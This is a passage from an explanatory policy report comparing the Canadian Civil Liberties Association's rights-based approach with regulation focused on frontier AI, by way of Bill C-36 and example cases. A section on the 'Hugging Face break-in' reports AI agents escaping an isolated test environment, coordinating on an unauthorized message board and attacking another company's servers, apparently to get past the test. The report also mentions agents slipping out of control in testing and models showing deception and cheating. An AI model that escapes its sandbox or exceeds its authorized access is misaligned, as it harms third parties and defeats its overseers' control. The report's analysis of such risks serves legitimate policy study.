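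She would have a better chance of getting an explanation. The bank would have to provide one on request if the decision could have a "legal or similarly significant effect" on her, as a refused loan very probably would. This is a higher threshold than the "significant impact" in Bill C-27. The explanation would have to cover the type of personal information the bank used, where it came from and the main factors in the decision. The bank would have 30 days to reply in plain language, extendable by up to 30 more, and could charge no more than a minimal fee. Missing the deadline would count as a refusal.

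If the explanation showed that the bank had relied on someone else's unpaid debt, Amina could ask the bank to correct its records. She could also make written representations to an employee with the power to review the decision, though the bank could still refuse the loan. The CCLA's AIDA recommendations contained nothing equivalent.

If the bank ignored her request, Amina could complain to a new Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner, who could investigate and issue a notice of contravention. She or the bank could then ask the commission that the commissioner belongs to for a review of the result, and the commission's orders could be appealed to the Federal Court.

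The bill's best-known penalties might not help her much. The commission could impose a penalty of up to $10 million or 3% of an organization's gross global revenue, whichever is greater. But Osler's *The Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (Bill C-36)* (2026) does not list failing to explain an automated decision among the breaches that can lead to such a penalty. The commission could order the bank to explain its decision, and knowingly disobeying that order would be an offence with a maximum fine of $25 million or 5% of gross global revenue. The bank could face this fine only after a complaint, an investigation and an order.

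Amina could not go straight to court under the bill either. Osler explains that people can sue for loss or injury only after a final finding against the organization, a compliance agreement or a conviction. They then have two years to sue. This rule protects companies from speculative lawsuits, but it makes every claim depend on how quickly the regulator acts and which cases it pursues.

The larger gap is that the automated-decision rules do not prohibit unfair decisions. A bank that explained its reasons honestly and considered Amina's letter would have complied, however harsh its lending criteria. If she believed the software had discriminated against her because of her race, she would have to prove it under a different law, the Canadian Human Rights Act. The bank's explanation might give her some of the evidence.

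The bill would not help her if a federal department had refused her a benefit, because it excludes government institutions covered by the Privacy Act. She would have to rely on the Treasury Board's directive and ask the Federal Court to review the decision. Even borrowers may have a long wait, because the law is unlikely to take effect until about 2030, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026).

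### Privacy as a "fundamental right"

The CCLA's first recommendation in 2023 was that the privacy law recognize privacy as a fundamental human right. Bill C-27's purpose clause referred only to a "right of privacy". Bill C-36 calls privacy a "fundamental right", although the same sentence recognizes organizations' need to use personal information.

In *Bill C-36 proposes empty privacy protections* (2026), the CCLA called the recognition "purely rhetorical" and said that other provisions undermined it. Gittens and colleagues, who advise businesses, expect the recognition to have practical consequences and to bring privacy more deference. Both could be right, since the recognition may influence a court in a close case without changing any of the bill's specific exceptions.

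Those exceptions support the CCLA's complaint. The bill keeps the "comparable cost" test that the CCLA wanted to delete. It also keeps the "legitimate interest" exception and extends it from collecting and using information without consent to disclosing it, although a company must first complete a written privacy impact assessment. The CCLA did better on definitions. The bill treats biometric information as sensitive if it can identify a person, as the CCLA had asked, and counts inferences about someone as personal information. The second change matters for AI because it can infer facts such as a pregnancy from shopping habits.

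### A new commission in place of the Privacy Commissioner

In 2023 the CCLA wanted the Privacy Commissioner to take responsibility for AI. Bill C-36 would instead move responsibility for private-sector privacy from the commissioner to a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission. Bill C-34 would create the commission, which would also enforce that bill's online safety rules. Cabinet would appoint the commission's five full-time members, one of whom would serve as Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner.

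OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36*, a campaign launched in 2026, asks people to write to their MPs in defence of the Privacy Commissioner. It welcomes the recognition of privacy as a fundamental right but objects that the commission would report to the AI minister, whose job includes attracting investors. The bill lets cabinet choose who is responsible for the act rather than naming the AI minister. If cabinet chooses no one, the role goes to the Minister of Industry, who has much the same conflict of interest. OpenMedia also says that no comparable democracy merges its privacy and safety regulators in this way, and Britain, Ireland and Australia do keep theirs separate.

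Other critics sound less like campaigners. A privacy lawyer writing on privacylawyer.ca (2026) expected the new commissioner to be "less independent and more beholden to the government" and was not yet convinced the change was a good idea. Geist called it "a stunning abrogation of good policy development", according to a round-up by PACC-CCAP, an association of privacy professionals.

Global News' *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work* reports that some experts praised the plan for the commission while others were concerned. One reasonable, practical argument for the commission is that a single regulator could investigate privacy and safety issues together, as when a chatbot collects a child's secrets and also encourages self-harm. Binding orders and large penalties are a weaker argument, because Parliament could give those powers to the Privacy Commissioner,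 who can now only investigate and seek a resolution. The commissioner called the bill "a pivotal step for privacy in Canada", but praising the bill as a whole does not show support for losing the role.

The CCLA objected to the "dilution" of the Privacy Commissioner's role as steward of commercial privacy protections but, unlike OpenMedia, did not make a detailed case against the commission. It was more specific about what would guide enforcement. The commission would have to consider economic growth, competition, innovation and Canada's trade obligations, along with the sensitivity of the information and the best interests of children.

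The commission would meet the CCLA's 2023 demands better than AIDA, under which the minister would have issued orders personally. It would also satisfy the CCLA's request for appeals to a court. But it would be less independent than the Privacy Commissioner, an officer of Parliament whose appointment both houses must approve. The bill would require the commission to consider growth and innovation, which would give it part of the conflict of interest that the CCLA had criticized in the minister.

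The change would also separate oversight of companies from oversight of government. The Privacy Commissioner would still supervise federal institutions under the Privacy Act. The commissioner investigated both Clearview and the RCMP, but a similar case under Bill C-36 would need two regulators. The CCLA had wanted one AI law to cover both sectors.

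## How does the CCLA's approach differ from one centred on catastrophic risk?

The CCLA has said very little about whether advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. In its July 2023 petition it wrote that "concerns about a killer robot takeover might be far-fetched", then turned to disinformation, lost jobs and biased decisions in health care, finance and criminal justice. Konikoff and colleagues attached the petition to their submission that September but did not discuss that risk.

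The CCLA does not appear to have published a position on the subject since. When the People's Consultation opened in January 2026, Israel's statement for the CCLA was about how AI is changing work, learning, relationships and policing. In the same press release, Fenwick McKelvey of Concordia University said that "AI's real existential threat is to democracy itself", but he was speaking for himself. The CCLA's priorities have changed little since 2023, but half a sentence from that year is weak evidence of what it thinks about the far more capable systems of late 2026.

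### The case for starting with the most capable models

People who worry most about catastrophe usually want to regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The main scientific reference for this approach is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Experts nominated by more than 30 countries, including Canada, advised on it. The report covers AI's possible role in cyberattacks and in making biological and chemical weapons, as well as loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Drawing on evidence from before December 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet cause loss of control but were improving in relevant abilities.

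The International AI Safety Report recommends no particular policy. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to severe harm.

Yoshua Bengio, the Montréal computer scientist who chairs the report, did recommend policies when he appeared before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on 5 February 2024. He wanted developers of the most capable systems to register them with the government and report their safety measures and test results. He also wanted AIDA's high-impact categories to include threats to national security and society, such as models that could help someone design a weapon. He wanted developers to show that a system was safe before they deployed it, and even before they finished training it.

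Bengio urged MPs to pass AIDA quickly, arguing that an imperfect law that regulators could adapt later was better than none. Less than three months later, the CCLA joined the call to withdraw the act. Bengio thought flexible regulations would help the law keep up with the technology, but the CCLA thought they would let cabinet avoid scrutiny. Both had a point. Canada ended up without AIDA or the better law the CCLA wanted.

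In November 2024 the federal government created the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a research body inside ISED that cannot stop a company from releasing a model. American states have gone further. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and protects whistleblowers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. These developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. According to the law firm O'Melveny, they must regularly send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and violations can cost up to $1 million each. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

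### Harm, evidence and the role of the state

An analysis of SB 53 by the California State Assembly describes a catastrophic risk as one that would kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The CCLA criticized AIDA for relying on measurable harm and wanted the law to count one person's loss of dignity. A threshold in deaths and dollars is an extreme case of that reliance, but it does not imply that smaller harms are unimportant. Discrimination and privacy laws mostly work by correcting or compensating for harm afterwards, which would be of little use after an engineered pandemic.

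The CCLA mainly wants to regulate uses of AI. The same face-matching software can unlock a phone or search a crowd of protesters, and only the search threatens freedom of assembly. Frontier laws instead regulate developers of powerful models, because a general-purpose model has too many possible uses to list in advance. A law on uses may not cover a dangerous model that nobody outside the company has used yet, but a frontier law will not cover a crude scoring formula that wrongly cuts off people's benefits.

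The two approaches also tend to rely on different evidence. The CCLA argues mostly from past events, such as police use of Clearview. Bengio and his colleagues also use laboratory studies, modelling and theory, because some of the harms they study have not occurred. That makes their case easier to dismiss as speculation, though less so than in 2023. In February 2026 Bengio said a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The article listed early signs of deception and cheating by AI models among the new developments.

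Both approaches nevertheless allow action before the evidence is complete. The CCLA asked for a moratorium on facial recognition until Canada had proper rules, without first requiring proof that each police force had misused it. Bengio proposes that developers demonstrate safety before deployment, which also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the technology.

The two approaches differ more over the role of the state. The CCLA sees police and intelligence agencies as among the main sources of danger, and thinks people need notice, explanations, prohibitions and courts for protection. Bengio's registry would instead give the government more information so that it could protect the public from companies and criminals. A government could abuse that information, but it could hardly prevent a catastrophe without knowing which models exist.

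Some experts at the February 2024 hearing wanted both kinds of protection. Catherine Régis, a law professor affiliated with Mila, the AI institute Bengio founded, stressed the urgency of binding rules and asked for human rights impact assessments and an AI commissioner independent of ISED. Ignacio Cofone of McGill University wanted AIDA to recognize harm to groups and to dignity, almost exactly as the CCLA did, but he urged MPs to keep the act's general approach.

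### A police facial recognition match

Suppose police run an image from a shop's security camera through facial recognition software and arrest Daniel, who was at home at the time. A rights-based regulator would ask whether the police had legal authority for the search, whether they told Daniel how they found him, and whether the software makes more mistakes with people of his race. Some of these questions would arise even if the search had identified the right man. The CCLA would go further and suspend such searches until Parliament had set rules for them.

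Its 2023 amendments might still not have helped Daniel. Parliament has limited power over city police, and the amendments included no right to compensation.

A frontier law would not help a man wrongly arrested because of a false face match, since ordinary face-matching software is not a frontier model and one wrongful arrest is not a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues left bias and privacy out of their 2026 report after covering both the year before. They do discuss "automation bias", people's tendency to trust AI output without enough scrutiny. This may be why the officer accepted the match too readily, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act was written to correct an officer's judgment.

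### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents escaped an environment meant to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorized message board, and roughly 700 took part in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). They were apparently trying to get past the test.

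This attack was much less serious than an AI takeover, but people worried about frontier AI had expected something like it. KQED reported that Hugging Face said the attack "matches the 'agentic attacker' scenario the industry has been forecasting". Bengio had told MPs in 2024 that AIDA seemed to miss risks that arise early in a system's life. The agents caused this damage while OpenAI was still testing them, before any customer could have complained.

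However, The Next Web reports that the incident fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules of SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. The critical incidents listed in a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) all involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, so a large break-in that physically hurt nobody could easily fail to qualify. OpenAI has since asked California for a tougher law.

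California relied on older, more general laws when its attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for misleading and endangering the public (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the case rests on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. If that is true, voluntary disclosure left out most of the incidents.

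The CCLA's proposals would have done little about the break-in at Hugging Face. A right to notice or an explanation helps people whom an AI system has assessed, but the agents involved were not assessing anyone. AIDA's definition of harm covered only individuals, so it would not have counted Hugging Face's losses. The CCLA's amendment on group harm was meant to protect communities, so it probably would not have covered those losses either.

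Privacy law might have covered part of the incident, because Hugging Face said the attackers accessed five customer datasets. But Canadian privacy law makes the organization that holds personal information responsible for protecting it. If the datasets contained personal information, a regulator might well have questioned Hugging Face, the victim, before OpenAI.

Rights-based laws work better against frontier developers when the complaint is about data. Federal and provincial privacy regulators jointly found that OpenAI had broken Canadian privacy laws in how it first trained ChatGPT. According to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, OpenAI had collected too much personal information, potentially including health conditions and political views, without valid consent. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reports that OpenAI told the regulators it had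 filtered out some identifying details and trained its models to refuse requests for private information. The investigation covered OpenAI's collection of personal information and was not designed to establish whether a model could break into another company's servers.

### Who checks the companies?

Supporters of the two approaches come closest to agreeing in their distrust of self-regulation. The CCLA wanted independent assessors to decide which systems were high-impact, and Bengio wanted developers to prove to a regulator that their systems were safe. SB 53, by contrast, relies much more on the companies. According to the Assembly's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for their disclosures and only requires them to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

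A dispute in February 2026 showed that a company that writes its own rules can write them vaguely. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". The CCLA had a similar fear about AIDA letting companies classify their own systems.

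Outside investigators can find out more. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI with a contractor, studying the Hugging Face incident for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. But they worked on OpenAI's premises with its permission, which a regulator with a legal right of entry would not need. The regulator could examine discrimination as well as hacking, although it would need different experts for each.

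### Security, secrecy and reports to the police

The two approaches are harder to reconcile on national security. A frontier regulator would learn about software weaknesses and weapons risks that it could not safely publish, and it would probably need help from intelligence agencies. The CCLA wanted to remove those agencies' exemption from AIDA. These aims are compatible if an independent body with access to secret material, such as Canada's existing National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, oversees the agencies. But people who may have been wrongly targeted would still have to trust findings they could not read in full.

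Monitoring users creates a more direct conflict. A company that wants to stop someone from using its chatbot to plan an attack has to look for signs of it in private conversations. According to Al-Sibai, in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, OpenAI monitors conversations this way and may refer serious threats to the police after a human review, a policy that angered many users.

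In Canada, the issue became urgent after the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Months earlier, OpenAI's systems had flagged violent conversations by the alleged shooter, and some employees had urged senior leaders to alert the police. The company banned the account but decided the conversations did not meet its standard for contacting police, according to The Peak. Thirty-seven lawsuits filed in California now accuse OpenAI of failing to act on warnings, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Alleged Role in Deadly Canadian School Shooting* (2026).

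The shooting was not a catastrophe under frontier AI laws' definition, but a duty to report dangerous users would rely on the same monitoring that might catch someone seeking help with a biological weapon. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (2026), a legal advocacy group separate from the CCLA, argues that proposals made after the shooting could subject Canadians' private AI conversations to state surveillance. The CCLA does not appear to have taken a public position on a reporting duty, although its criticism of Bill C-22 suggests that it would want strict limits.

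Canada's private-sector privacy law already allows a company to disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life. A narrow duty to report specific and imminent threats would therefore be a smaller change than it sounds. A duty to report anything suspicious would be much worse, because companies afraid of lawsuits would report novelists, people in distress and teenagers making bad jokes to the police, and some people would stop asking for help.

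### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some critics argue that warnings about human extinction draw attention away from the harms AI is already causing. The CCLA did not make this argument when it set aside the prospect of a robot takeover in its petition, but the argument matters to any group competing for legislators' time.

The best experimental evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). It reports three online survey experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines about existential risks, another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated different outcomes of AI on measures including how capable AI was of causing them, how likely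 they were and how much they would matter.

The headlines about existential risks raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause such risks by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall, and participants in every group of the third study still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

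In the second study, however, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses, and the larger third study did not reproduce it.

The experiments are good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make the public stop caring about bias or job losses, but they can't show how legislators respond. Survey participants can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another, whereas a committee has limited time, so time spent on bioweapons reduces the time left for facial recognition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise concludes that the findings don't settle how the narratives affect institutional agendas, funding and regulatory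 attention.

Even if officials neglect present harms, talk of catastrophe may not be the cause. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each causal claim in the distraction argument, including the claim that warnings about existential risk increased hype and investment. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT increased investment in AI and this investment then led to more concern about existential risk.

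The International AI Safety Report may be an example of institutional distraction, since it dropped bias and privacy to concentrate on frontier risks. The stated aim was to complement other work, including that of a United Nations scientific panel. This division of labour is sensible if governments give the other work as much attention.

Economic growth seems to get more attention in Ottawa than catastrophic risk does. The June 2026 national strategy set targets of up to 250,000 new jobs through AI adoption by 2031 and a rise in business use of AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. Ha (2026) reports in *PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details* that the strategy gave few details on how the government would protect Canadians from AI's harms.
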